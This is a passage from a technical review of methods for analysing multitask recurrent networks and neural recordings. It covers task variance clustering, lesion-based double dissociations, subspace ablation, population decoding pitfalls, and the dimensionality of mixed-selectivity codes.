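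For each unit $i$ and task $A$, Yang and colleagues computed the *task variance*, which is the variance of the unit's activity across stimulus conditions, averaged over time:

$$\mathrm{TV}_i(A) = \left\langle \bigl(r_i(j,t) - \bar r_i(t)\bigr)^2 \right\rangle_{j,t}.$$

Here $r_i(j,t)$ is the activity in condition $j$ at time $t$, and $\bar r_i(t)$ is its mean over conditions. They switched off the network's noise, so the variance reflects only the stimulus and what follows from it. To compare two tasks, they used the *fractional task variance*:

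$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{TV}_i(A) - \mathrm{TV}_i(B)}{\mathrm{TV}_i(A) + \mathrm{TV}_i(B)}.$$

A unit scores +1 if it varies only in task $A$, −1 if it varies only in task $B$, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A score of 0.5 means the unit's variance in $A$ is three times its variance in $B$.

The measure does not capture how a unit encodes the stimulus. A unit could encode the stimulus direction in one task and the chosen response in another and still score 0. A unit that responds only to the task cue has no task variance, so it is excluded from the analysis.

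A unit can also be both specialised by fractional task variance and conjunctive by the interaction tests for mixed selectivity. The gating unit $\tfrac{1}{2}s_1(1 + k)$ is strongly conjunctive by those tests. But if the two values of the cue $k$ define two tasks, the unit varies in only one of them, so its fractional task variance is +1 and it counts as completely specialised.

Yang and colleagues scaled each unit's 20 task variances so that the largest was 1, then grouped similar units with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They found about 15 clusters. One was selective mainly in the Anti tasks, and two others in decisions about the first and second input channel. A fourth served decisions both with and without a delay.

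Lesions confirmed that the clusters affected task performance. The clearest case involved two tasks in which stimuli arrive in both channels and the network must ignore one channel. One group of units varied mainly in the first task, another mainly in the second, and a third equally in both. Cutting the first group's outgoing connections made the network fail only the first task, and cutting the second group's made it fail only the second. Cutting the shared group's connections impaired performance on all the decision-making tasks.

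Neuropsychologists call the reversal between the first two groups a *double dissociation*. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because almost any damage may disrupt a difficult task while sparing an easy one. In a double dissociation, each lesion disrupts the task that the other spares, so difficulty cannot explain both results.

### When clusters appear

To find out what produces clusters, Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two weight initialisations, four penalties on the weights and four on activity. The activation function mattered most. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or rectified units had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh, $\max(0, \tanh x)$, had two. The clustering procedure could not return fewer than two clusters, so the networks with two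 may have had no real groups.

No standard recurrent network with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the successful networks with these activations were all gated, meaning they have extra units that control how quickly activity changes. The gated architecture could therefore explain the tanh result, although this is less likely because architecture made little difference among softplus and rectified networks. Training tasks one after another, while protecting earlier learning, also produced more mixed units.

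Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, offer an explanation for specialised units based on interference. Computations that could disturb each other need perpendicular directions of activity. Two activity patterns are perpendicular when multiplying their entries unit by unit gives products that sum to zero. If no entry can be negative, every product must be zero, so no unit can be active in both patterns. Tanh units can take negative values, so patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though both units are active in each. A penalty on activity strengthens specialisation by discouraging units from staying active when they are not needed.

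The argument does not fit all the evidence. Rectified tanh is never negative, yet most of Yang's networks with that activation had the minimum number of clusters. But Driscoll and colleagues found that networks with non-negative activations had sparse selectivity, meaning that many units varied very little in many parts of the tasks. The results may differ partly because Driscoll and colleagues measured variance separately for each period of a task, and because sparse selectivity does not have to form clusters. Yang's networks also clustered to a similar degree across penalties on activity, so the penalty cannot be the main cause of clustering in those networks. It is still unclear whether saturation or the lack of negative values matters more.

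### Groups that carry out shared computations

Driscoll and colleagues also examined what clusters of units compute. They trained networks on 15 tasks adapted from Yang's set and located each network's *fixed points*, the states where activity stays constant as long as the input does. Some fixed points attract nearby states, so they can store a memory. A ring of them can store a direction, with each point standing for one angle. Driscoll and colleagues call such an arrangement, together with the movement of activity around it, a *dynamical motif*.

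Networks reused motifs across tasks. For example, they used the same ring of fixed points in a task where they had to remember a stimulus and respond towards it, and in another where they had to respond in the opposite direction. Driscoll and colleagues checked this by gradually changing the task cue from one task to the other and following the fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly without breaking up. Much larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

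For the 15-task networks, Driscoll and colleagues divided each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response, and clustered units by their variance in each period. They then silenced clusters in six example lesions. Removing a cluster that was active when the network responded after a delay impaired only tasks with a delayed response. Normally, the ring of fixed points lies in directions that do not affect the output during the memory period, then rotates into directions that do when the signal to respond arrives. After the lesion the ring barely rotated, which explains the impairment, although activity during the stimulus period had hardly changed. Removing a cluster for "opposite direction" stimuli left the fixed points of the ordinary memory task almost unchanged.

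These lesions suggest that a network often divides naturally into computations that several tasks share, and learning experiments support this. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks, one that required an opposite response and one that required memory, then froze everything except the cue weights for a new task that combined the two. The networks learned it about as quickly as networks that had first practised all 14 other tasks. Networks without practice in opposite responses learned more slowly and less reliably.

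The evidence from lesions is narrower than the evidence for sharing. All six lesions were made in one softplus network of 128 units. The cut-off that separates clusters was arbitrary, and Driscoll and colleagues merged neighbouring clusters for two of the lesions. The tasks also use fixed inputs that the network's actions cannot change. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, the neurobiologist Kanaka Rajan asks whether the same network would run a robot if it had a body.

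For tanh networks, Driscoll and colleagues concluded that clusters exist but do not correspond to single units. They reached this conclusion because the task periods that resembled each other in the other networks also did so in tanh networks, even though selectivity was not sparse. Similar variance patterns do not show that one computation can fail while another survives, so the claim still needed an ablation test.

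### Searching for task-specific directions

Saha and colleagues provide such a test. They multiply the hidden state by a square matrix, $z = Qh$, and divide the result into a block $z_A$ for task $A$, a block $z_B$ for task $B$ and a residual block for everything else. They use three families of transformation:

- A *permutation* only reorders the units, so each block is a set of units.
- An *orthogonal* transformation rotates the axes and preserves all distances and angles, so the blocks are perpendicular sets of directions.
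- An *invertible* transformation may also stretch and shear the space, so the blocks can lie at other angles to each other.

Every permutation is orthogonal, and every orthogonal transformation is invertible.

An invertible transformation can separate two tasks that no rotation can separate. Suppose a network has two units, and task $A$ reads $h_1$ while task $B$ reads $h_1 + h_2$. A lesion that removes one direction must remove $(1, -1)$ to spare $B$, or $(0, 1)$ to spare $A$. These directions are not perpendicular, so no rotation provides both, but the invertible transformation $z = (h_1,\; h_1 + h_2)$ does. Setting its first coordinate to zero turns the state $(1, 1)$ into $(0, 2)$, which erases what $A$ reads and preserves what $B$ reads. Setting the second to zero instead gives $(1, -1)$, which has the opposite effect.

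A softplus unit can never have an activity of −1, so the second lesion puts a softplus network in a state it could not reach by itself. This is a general problem with ablation. If $B$ instead read $h_1 + 0.01h_2$, erasing its input from $(1, 1)$ would require $h_2 = -100$. Without a limit on stretching, a linear map could separate any two readouts that are not exactly parallel. Saha and colleagues therefore limit the *condition number*, the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch that $Q$ applies, which is 1 for a rotation.

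To find $Q$, they train it together with two linear readouts, $f_A$ and $f_B$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task}(f_A(z_A), y^A) + \mathcal{L}_{task}(f_B(z_B), y^B) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}.$$

The targets $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the correct outputs for the two tasks, and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ keeps $Q$ within its family. This objective makes each block sufficient for its own task, but it does not prevent a block from also containing the other task's information, so separation has to be tested by ablation. At every time step of new trials, Saha and colleagues transform the state, set one block to zero, transform it back and let the network continue.

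They summarise the damage in a *double dissociation index*:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\bigl(\min(\Delta_1^{sel}, \Delta_2^{sel}) - \max(\Delta_1^{col}, \Delta_2^{col}),\; 0\bigr).$$

Each $\Delta^{sel}$ is the loss of accuracy on the task that an ablation targets, and each $\Delta^{col}$ is the collateral loss on the other task. The index compares the smaller of the two targeted losses with the larger of the two collateral losses.

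Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks to judge either motion or colour, depending on a cue. Intact accuracy was 87.2% for both judgements. Ablating the motion block reduced motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Ablating the colour block reduced colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The intended losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the larger side effect is 0.036, so these averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing between two answers is right half the time, so a perfect separation that reduced each judgement to guessing would score about 0.37. The invertible map scored three quarters of that. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero for every block size tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions.

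The main comparison uses networks of 256 units that learned 11 of Yang's tasks to above 95% accuracy. Saha and colleagues chose Anti and DM1 because the two tasks seem to share no computation:

| How the blocks were found | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

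In the softplus networks, 74% of the units had a fractional task variance beyond ±0.5, so sorting units was enough for a clear dissociation. In the tanh networks, 30% did, and ablating the most specialised units did at least as much collateral damage as intended damage. Searching over permutations for a better selection of units raised the index only to 0.08. The rotation separated the tasks much better. It leaves the geometry of the population states unchanged, so for this pair of tasks the tanh networks had separable parts that no division into units could isolate.

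These scores also have a practical ceiling below 1. A response is correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, so a random response is correct 20% of the time. A network that drops from 95% correct to chance therefore scores 0.75. The softplus networks' scores are close to that value, although a damaged network can also do worse than chance.

### How far the result reaches

Saha and colleagues tested three of the 55 possible pairs of the eleven tasks. Only one pair, Anti and DM1, showed a dissociation. The other two each paired DM1 with a variant of it, one that added a delay and one that added a channel to ignore. Even with the best block size and limit on stretching, the invertible map scored no more than 0.052 on these two pairs in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. Saha and colleagues take this as reassurance that a flexible map does not create dissociations wherever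 it is applied.

However, a network can score near zero and still have separate parts. Suppose a network has one set of directions for comparing stimuli and another for remembering them. DM1 needs only the comparison, while the delayed version needs both. Suppose also that removing the memory directions lowers performance by 0.6 on the delayed task and not at all on DM1, and that removing the comparison directions lowers it by 0.6 on both. The index is then 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, even though the two parts are distinct. The motifs that Driscoll and colleagues describe are parts of this kind, so an index defined on pairs of tasks will tend to miss them. Testing a shared part requires predicting which tasks each ablation will impair.

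Saha and colleagues also do not state how many multitask networks they used to calculate the scores for Anti and DM1, so it is hard to judge how much the scores vary between networks.

They ran their controls for random subspaces only on the ten motion-and-colour networks, so these controls don't show how a random rotation would score on Anti and DM1. In the ten networks, the learned invertible maps scored 0.261 on average. For each map they tried 100 random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts in random directions, and these averaged 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. The random maps are easy to beat because a random block of 15 directions out of 256 contains on average only about 6% of the variance, so removing it should do little damage. Random blocks chosen among the directions in which activity varies most would be a harder comparison. The shuffled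 answers are a more informative control because those maps went through the same training on the same activity.

The softplus networks score 0.70 with the invertible map and 0.73 with the rotation, even though every rotation is also an invertible map, so the best invertible map cannot do worse than the best rotation. Saha and colleagues don't explain this, but the most likely reason is how they chose the final map. They start the invertible map from the learned rotation, save versions during training and keep the one with the largest sum of intended losses, which is a quick substitute for the index they compute offline. That sum ignores side effects and can grow when only one loss grows. For example, losses of 0.75 and 0.75 with a side effect of 0.02 add up to 1.50 and give an index of 0.73. Losses of 0.80 and 0.74 with a side effect of 0.04 add up to 1.54, so they would keep that version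 even though its index is only 0.70.

Chance may also contribute. Each accuracy comes from 500 trials, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points when accuracy is near 20%, and the index combines several accuracies. A difference of 0.03 is therefore not evidence that rotation suits softplus networks better. The rise from 0.37 to 0.47 in tanh networks could also be due to chance, but this is less likely.

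Ablating the residual block in the motion-and-colour networks reduced accuracy from 87.2% to 72.4% for motion and to 72.0% for colour. Both judgements therefore depended on directions that the method had assigned to neither, so a successful separation does not show that each judgement uses only the directions assigned to it.

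## Decoding task variables from the population

The readouts that Saha and colleagues trained on each block of the hidden state were decoders. A decoder can also be used alone, by fitting a weighted sum of all the units to a task variable and counting how often its predictions are right on new data. This can reveal information spread so thinly across units that no single unit shows it clearly. But high accuracy does not always mean that the network represents the variable, and how to interpret it depends heavily on what counts as new data.

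### Fitting and testing a decoder

Suppose the variable takes two values, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The experimenter runs many trials of every condition, records the population state $h_i$ at one time step of each trial $i$, and divides the trials into a training set and a test set. On the $n$ training trials, an algorithm finds the weights $w$ and the constant $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ell\bigl(y_i\,(w \cdot h_i + \theta)\bigr) + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

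The function $\ell$ is large when the prediction has the wrong sign and small when it has the right sign by a wide margin. The second term, the *regularisation*, penalises large weights. Without it, a decoder with many units and few trials can fit the noise of the training set exactly and then fail on the test set. The experimenter chooses $\lambda$ using a third set of trials, because choosing it on the test set would inflate the score, and then repeats the procedure at every time step.

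*Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021) gives a typical example. The network sorted images into 20 categories, and the decoder was a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes. Each variable, layer and time step had a separate decoder, trained on 800 images and tested on 200. With 200 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 55% on a two-valued variable would be weak evidence that the decoder beat chance.

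The experimenter finds the chance level by repeating the whole procedure perhaps 1,000 times, shuffling the labels each time. The chance level can differ from one half. If 70% of trials share a value, a decoder that ignores the network and always guesses that value is right 70% of the time.

Networks without noise need more care because every repeat of a condition produces the same state, so the test trials are copies of the training trials. Suppose there are 24 conditions and 100 units, and the 24 states are in *general position*, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. A linear decoder can then fit any labelling of the conditions. There are 2,704,156 ways to label 12 of them +1 and the rest −1, and all of these would score 100%, including the meaningless ones. Shuffling the labels of whole conditions reveals this problem, because the shuffled labels also score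 100%. A trial-by-trial shuffle would miss it, because copies of one state would receive conflicting labels and accuracy would drop to about 50%.

Decoding accuracy in a noiseless network also does not measure the size of a signal. A decoder can recover $a$ perfectly from a unit with the response $0.001a$. If the experimenter adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the recorded activity, accuracy from that unit falls to 50.4%, while a unit with the response $a$ still gives almost 100%. Plotting accuracy against the amount of added noise is therefore more informative than reporting a single score.

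### Leaving out whole conditions

A stricter test trains the decoder on some conditions and tests it on others. Its result depends on how the second variable affects the state. With two binary variables and the overall mean subtracted, any set of four states can be written as

$$h = a\,u + b\,v + ab\,m,$$

where $u$, $v$ and $m$ are vectors with one entry per unit. A decoder for $a$ trained only at $b = +1$ sees two states, $v + (u+m)$ and $v - (u+m)$. The widest margin lies along $u+m$, with the boundary passing through $v$. At $b = -1$ its output is

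$$(u+m)\cdot(h - v) = a\,\bigl(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert m\rVert^2\bigr) - 2\,(u+m)\cdot v.$$

The decoder can fail for two reasons. If the interaction $m$ is at least as strong as $u$, the first term vanishes or changes sign. If $b$ moves the state along the direction the decoder reads, the second term shifts every output to one side. *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) separated these causes in trained recurrent networks by comparing two decoders. The first kept its trained boundary, and its error rose with the share of mixed variance and fell as the directions of the two variables came closer to perpendicular. The second aligned the centre of the test states with that of the training states, which removed the shift and left the interaction as the only possible cause of errors.

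Generalisation can also work in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose two units have responses $a + 0.3b$ and $0.6b + 0.5ab$. A decoder for $a$ trained at $b = +1$ gets only one of the two conditions at $b = -1$ right, which is chance level, while a decoder trained at $b = -1$ gets both conditions at $b = +1$ right. *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments* (2022) uses a measure that includes both directions, training in context A and testing in context B and then the reverse.

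### Training at one time and testing at another

One can also train a decoder on the states at time $t_1$ and test it on those at $t_2$. If it works at $t_2$, the network encodes the variable along the same direction at both times. If decoders trained separately at each time work at that time but not at the other, the network encodes the variable at both times but along different directions.

The second pattern is easy to mistake for a simple loss of strength. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, a study of monkeys that saw a cue, remembered its location through a delay and then looked there. Spaak and colleagues randomly split the trials into two halves and, in each half, computed the difference in every neuron's average activity between two locations. They then correlated these differences across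 neurons, taking one half at $t_1$ and the other at $t_2$. The correlation $r(t_1, t_2)$ is near zero if the halves have no pattern in common. They called a code dynamic only if $r(t_1, t_2)$ was significantly below both $r(t_1, t_1)$ and $r(t_2, t_2)$.

A short calculation shows why both comparisons matter. Suppose the pattern stays the same and only its strength changes, with variance $S_1$ across neurons at $t_1$ and $S_2$ at $t_2$, while each half adds independent noise of variance $q$. Then

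$$r(t_1,t_1) = \frac{S_1}{S_1+q}, \qquad r(t_2,t_2) = \frac{S_2}{S_2+q}, \qquad r(t_1,t_2) = \sqrt{r(t_1,t_1)\,r(t_2,t_2)}.$$

If the first two correlations are 0.8 and 0.2, the third is their geometric mean, 0.4. A test that compared it only with 0.8 would report a changing code. But 0.4 is above 0.2, and a geometric mean can never be lower than both of its numbers. In a noiseless network, all three correlations equal 1 unless the pattern itself changes.

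The monkeys' neural code for the cue's location changed while they processed and stored it, and again when they responded, but was stable late in the delay. The relations between the activity patterns for different locations stayed much the same throughout. Spaak and colleagues traced the changes in the code to different neurons encoding the location at different times and to some neurons changing which location they preferred.

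They tested significance by finding clusters of neighbouring time points that passed a threshold and comparing the largest cluster with the largest one in each of 1,000 shuffles. This avoids the false positives that come from testing each time step separately.

Decoding across time is directly useful for studying a controller because the controller's output weights are the same at every step. A variable encoded along different directions at different times can drive the action only when it is encoded along directions that those weights read out.

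### Decoding a conjunction

To look for conjunctive coding in the population, the experimenter trains a linear decoder on the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$. The right benchmark is 75% rather than 50%, because a linear decoder can reach 75% accuracy from an additive code by getting three of the four combinations right, though it cannot get all four. An accuracy of 70% may therefore be far above the shuffled baseline and still be no evidence of an interaction.

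The 75% ceiling holds only if all four combinations occur equally often. If (+1, +1) makes up 40% of trials, (−1, −1) 10%, and the other two 25% each, a decoder that gets only the rarest combination wrong scores 90%. Balancing the combinations also makes the exclusive-or uncorrelated with $a$ and with $b$, so neither variable alone helps predict it.

Leaving out one of the four combinations is a surprisingly poor test. Take the code $(a, b, g\,ab)$, where $g$ sets the strength of the interaction, and train a widest-margin decoder on three conditions, with outputs of +1 where $a$ and $b$ differ and −1 at (+1, +1). At the omitted condition (−1, −1), where the output should also be negative, it is

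$$-1 + \frac{4}{1 + 2g^2}.$$

Without an interaction, the output is +3. In the conjunctive code with $g = 1$, it is $+\tfrac{1}{3}$, which still has the wrong sign, even though a decoder trained on all four conditions decodes the exclusive-or perfectly. The sign becomes correct only when $g$ exceeds about 1.22. Passing the test therefore requires the interaction to dominate the single variables, not merely to exist.

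Held-out combinations are more useful when the variables have more values. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* examined prefrontal neurons in a task that required comparing two numbers. The answer, "same" or "different", depends on the combination of numbers, as in exclusive-or, but with several numbers there are many pairs of each kind. The decision could be decoded for number pairs left out of the decoder's training, so the decoder had not merely stored the answer for each training pair. The decision occupied a small subspace that did not depend on the numbers, while the activity for the numbers also carried details such as their order.

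When a task requires a conjunction, a decoder trained to detect it may be detecting the response instead. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice ran through a virtual maze whose walls were first black or white. After a delay averaging 1.2 seconds, black appeared on one side and white on the other, and the mouse had to turn towards the colour it had seen earlier. The rewarded turn was therefore the exclusive-or of the two cues. But the running patterns for left and right choices diverged soon after the later cue appeared, and from then on a decoder for the conjunction may have been detecting the movement. In a controller whose action is the exclusive-or, a linear decoder must succeed at the moment of response, because the output layer already decodes the action linearly. Decoding the conjunction before the response, or decoding one that the task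 never required, is more informative.

### What a nonlinear decoder adds

A *nonlinear decoder*, such as a small neural network, is unsuitable for detecting conjunctive coding because it can combine the variables itself. In the mouse task, it could compute the correct turn from neurons that each encode only one of the two cues.

A nonlinear decoder can test whether information is present in any form. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) distinguish information that is present from information that is *explicit*, meaning accessible to downstream structures. Their example is the retina, which contains the information needed to recognise an object, but not in a form that can be read out easily. In a controller, the most relevant downstream structure is the output layer, which is linear, so a linear decoder tests whether that layer could use the variable as it stands. If a linear decoder fails and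 a nonlinear one succeeds, later recurrent steps could still transform the variable into a form that the output layer can use.

### The prefrontal recordings

The best-known study to use decoders on mixed selectivity is by Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, who also introduced the single-unit index $\zeta$. They analysed 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial the monkey saw one of four objects, then one of the remaining three, and had to remember both and their order. The type of memory test was fixed within each block of 100 to 150 trials. It was either recognition, in which the monkey judged whether a second sequence matched the first, or recall, in which it was shown three objects and had to look at the two it had seen, in order. Four first objects, three second objects and two tasks give 24 conditions. The neurons were not all recorded at the same time,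 so the researchers combined responses from separate trials into artificial population states.

Before any manipulation, decoding accuracy for the task type and for each object peaked near 100%. They then removed what they called classical selectivity. For the task type, they added noise to each neuron's responses until its average was the same in recognition and in recall, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. A linear decoder could still recover the task type from the population. Its accuracy started at chance and rose through the trial, approaching that of the intact population. They found the same for the objects, and got similar results when they subtracted each neuron's entire additive response.

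If the two class averages coincide, any linear decoder has the same average output for both classes. Its outputs therefore cannot be positive for every condition in one class and negative for every condition in the other, so it must misclassify at least one condition. If the states are otherwise in general position, this is the only restriction. Any 23 of the 24 conditions can then be classified correctly, with the output for the remaining condition far enough on the wrong side to make the two class averages equal.

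Four conditions are enough to see it. Let the two units follow $b$ and $ab$, so that neither depends on $a$ on average:

| a | b | State (b, ab) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

The states for $a = +1$ lie at two diagonally opposite corners of a square, and the states for $a = -1$ lie at the other two. A line can classify three of the four corners correctly, which gives 75% accuracy.

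With $c$ conditions, the ceiling is $(c-1)/c$. Before the first object appears, the only conditions are the two task types, so the ceiling is 50%, which is chance. The ceiling rises to 87.5% after the first object, when there are eight conditions, and to 95.8% after the second, when there are 24. This explains why accuracy could rise as the monkey saw more objects. Additive neurons could not produce such a rise, because removing their average response to the task type would leave identical states for the two tasks, and accuracy would stay at chance throughout.

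But the remaining accuracy depends on training the decoder on every condition. If one condition is left out of training and the decoder classifies the other 23 correctly, it must misclassify the one left out, because the averages are equal. Nonlinear mixing lets a readout learn the answer for each combination of objects, but it doesn't provide a direction for task type that generalizes to new combinations.

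### Counting classifications

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues also asked how many classifications a linear readout could perform in total. There are $2^c$ ways to label $c$ conditions with 0 or 1. They estimated the number $N_c$ of labellings that a linear classifier could carry out on held-out trials, and defined the dimensionality of the code as

$$d = \log_2 N_c.$$

The recorded neurons reached the maximum of $d = 8$ during the delay after the first object. They reached $d = 24$ during the delay after the second, so all 16.8 million labellings were possible. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity and matching noise stayed below 8. "Grandmother cells" would also give $d = 24$, but they do not explain the advantage, because the recorded responses were not sparse enough and the sparsest ones contributed little.

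Rigotti, Barak and colleagues then compared correct and error trials in the recall task, using the 121 neurons with enough errors for a fair comparison. With 12 conditions, dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet the decoder for each object, trained on correct trials, worked equally well on error trials, so the monkeys' prefrontal activity still contained information about both objects when they responded wrongly. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers removed the additive part of each neuron's response and became negligible when they removed the nonlinear part. They concluded that errors are associated with weaker nonlinear mixing. However, a difference is harder to detect once the nonlinear part is removed, because additive responses to the two objects span at most six dimensions on both correct and error trials.

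To plot more than 237 neurons, they created additional ones by reassigning a recorded neuron's responses to different objects. They checked that this added no artificial dimensions, but the method still assumes that unrecorded neurons resemble recorded ones with the objects exchanged.

Nor is $d$ generally the number of dimensions that the states occupy. For $c$ states in general position in $D$ dimensions, the exact number of possible classifications is

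$$2\sum_{k=0}^{D}\binom{c-1}{k}.$$

Four states in a plane allow up to 14 classifications (a base-2 logarithm of 3.8), and 24 states in seven dimensions allow up to 781,312 (a logarithm of 19.6). Neurons with pure selectivity also place the 24 conditions in seven dimensions, three for each object and one for the task type. But the conditions then lie on a regular grid, which allows fewer classifications, and noise makes some of those unreliable. The maximum, $d = 24$, is easier to interpret because it requires the states to span every dimension available to 24 points. A lower value means that some classifications are impossible, but it doesn't indicate how many dimensions are missing.

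A high count is also less distinctive than it first seemed. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the *shattering dimensionality*, a related measure of linear separability, and found it near its maximum in every cortical region they studied. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) trained artificial networks with connections of rank 1 to 6, so the recurrent input could move the units' internal variables in at most six directions. The dimensionality of the activity still grew with the number of units, because each unit's nonlinearity adds directions to the activity. A network can therefore have high-dimensional activity while its recurrent dynamics depend on only a few quantities.

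High dimensionality that comes from nonlinear mixing does not necessarily exist to support flexible readouts. Johnston and colleagues expect brains to mix features even when no relevant task needs the combination, because mixing improves reliability. But responding differently to similar inputs conflicts with responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied this trade-off in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, using neurons that mix their sources through random connections. The balance depends on how sparsely the mixed neurons respond.

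### False positives

Pohl, Barack and colleagues (2026) offer useful terms for describing a response. It may be *sensitive* to a feature, *specific* to it, *invariant* to other features, or *functional*, meaning that something downstream uses it. High decoding accuracy shows sensitivity, but the other properties require further tests.

Correlation between variables is the most common source of misleading accuracy. If $a$ and $b$ agree on 90% of trials and the network represents only $b$, a decoder for $a$ will be right on those trials and wrong on the rest. Reporting accuracy separately for the trials where they disagree exposes the problem, and training the decoder on equal numbers of trials from all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ prevents it. Neither is possible if some combination never occurs, which is common when the network's own actions determine its next inputs.

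Decoding can also succeed simply because the current input contains the variable. The weights $W_{in}$ feed the input directly into the hidden state, so a decoder may find a stimulus there even if the network does not use it. Decoding from an untrained network often gives the same result. For comparison, one can decode the variable from the input alone, or decode from the hidden state once the input no longer contains the variable.

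*Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) provides a proper test of memory. The networks received a new random number at every step, and a linear decoder had to recover the first number from the hidden state at step 100. The numbers were independent, so later inputs carried no information about the first. Networks whose units formed a chain, each passing activity to the next, did better than networks with random orthogonal connections, and this held for three different nonlinearities.

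Even when units do hold a variable in memory, that memory may be a by-product of the computation. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* shows that units that contribute nothing to a circuit's internal variables can carry redundant copies of them, so decoding a variable from a group of units does not show that the computation depends on that group.

### False negatives

A linear decoder can miss a variable that the network represents precisely. Suppose two units in a controller that moves an agent have activities $s\cos\varphi$ and $s\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the heading and $s$ is the speed, either 1 or 2. The slow states form a circle inside the circle of fast states. If all headings are equally common, and both speeds are too, no straight line can classify more than two thirds of the states correctly by speed. A decoder given the squared activities can add them to obtain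 $s^2$ and makes no errors. A linear decoder also works well within a narrow range of headings, so a simple way to look for this kind of code is to fit separate decoders at different values of another variable.

A decoder can also miss a variable because of its timing. If a network carries a binary variable at only 5 of 100 time steps, a decoder that is perfect at those steps and at chance at the others scores 52.5% over the whole trial. As in tests on single units, a signal that reverses halfway through the trial may disappear entirely when the time steps are analysed together, and analysing each step separately avoids this.

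A standard recurrent network has fixed weights after training, so if a stimulus has left the input but still affects a later action, the hidden state must carry information about it at every step in between. If a decoder finds nothing during that interval, the decoder or its training data is inadequate. The same result in a brain is harder to interpret because, as Spaak and colleagues note, a brain may hold a memory for a time in short-term changes to its synapses, without continuous activity.

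## Separating variables into axes and measuring the geometry of the code

A decoder fitted to one variable shows that the population state carries that variable, but not how the variable's direction relates to the directions of other variables. Two variables may have perpendicular or nearly identical directions, and a direction may rotate as a third variable changes. Separate decoders can reach similar accuracy in all these cases. To distinguish these cases, researchers either give each variable its own axes or summarize the arrangement of the population states with a few numbers.

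### One axis per variable

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) introduced *targeted dimensionality reduction*. Two monkeys watched moving coloured dots and judged either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. The analysis pooled data from 388 single neurons with 1,014 recordings that each picked up several neurons.

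It begins with a regression for each unit $i$:

$$r_i = \beta_i^{choice}\,x_{choice} + \beta_i^{motion}\,x_{motion} + \beta_i^{colour}\,x_{colour} + \beta_i^{context}\,x_{context} + \beta_i^{0}.$$

The coefficients for one variable across all units form a vector. This vector is the direction in which the population state moves when that variable changes and the others stay fixed. To reduce noise, Mante and colleagues kept only the part of each vector that lay within the first 12 principal components of the activity. They then orthogonalised the four vectors by subtracting from each one its overlap with those already processed. Projecting the state onto the four resulting perpendicular axes gives a time course for each variable.

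During a trial, the state moved gradually along the choice axis while the evidence pushed it away along the motion and colour axes, in an arc that returned by the time the dots disappeared. Irrelevant motion deflected the state about as far as relevant motion did, which is hard to reconcile with irrelevant input being filtered out before it reaches this area. Trajectories from one half of the trials explained 94% of the variance in those from the other half.

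Mante and colleagues also estimated the axes separately for each context and found that they spanned largely overlapping subspaces. If motion moves the state along $u + m$ in one context and along $u - m$ in the other, then $m$ is the interaction between motion and context, which is what conjunctive coding would produce. Stable axes therefore mean a weak interaction. The correct choice is a nonlinear function of cue and stimuli, but the regression includes choice as a separate variable, which accounts for the nonlinearity.

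The regression has no product terms, so it cannot detect an interaction. A unit that follows the product $ab$ gets a coefficient of zero for both $a$ and $b$. To find conjunctive coding with regression, analysts have to add the product as another variable or, as Mante and colleagues did, fit each context separately and compare the axes.

They also trained a recurrent network on an analogous task, with two noisy inputs, a context input and one linear output that had to reach +1 or −1. The context input did not change the strength of the two sensory inputs, so the network selected the relevant input through its recurrent dynamics. The network reproduced the main features of the recordings.

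### The order of orthogonalisation

Perpendicular axes are convenient to plot, but the regression vectors are rarely perpendicular, and the axes produced by orthogonalizing them depend on which vector comes first. Suppose there are two units, and the regression vectors are (1, 0) for choice and (0.8, 0.6) for colour. If choice comes first, its axis is (1, 0), and removing the overlap from the colour vector gives (0, 1) as the colour axis. If colour comes first, its axis is (0.8, 0.6), and the choice axis becomes (0.6, −0.8), 53 degrees away from (1, 0).

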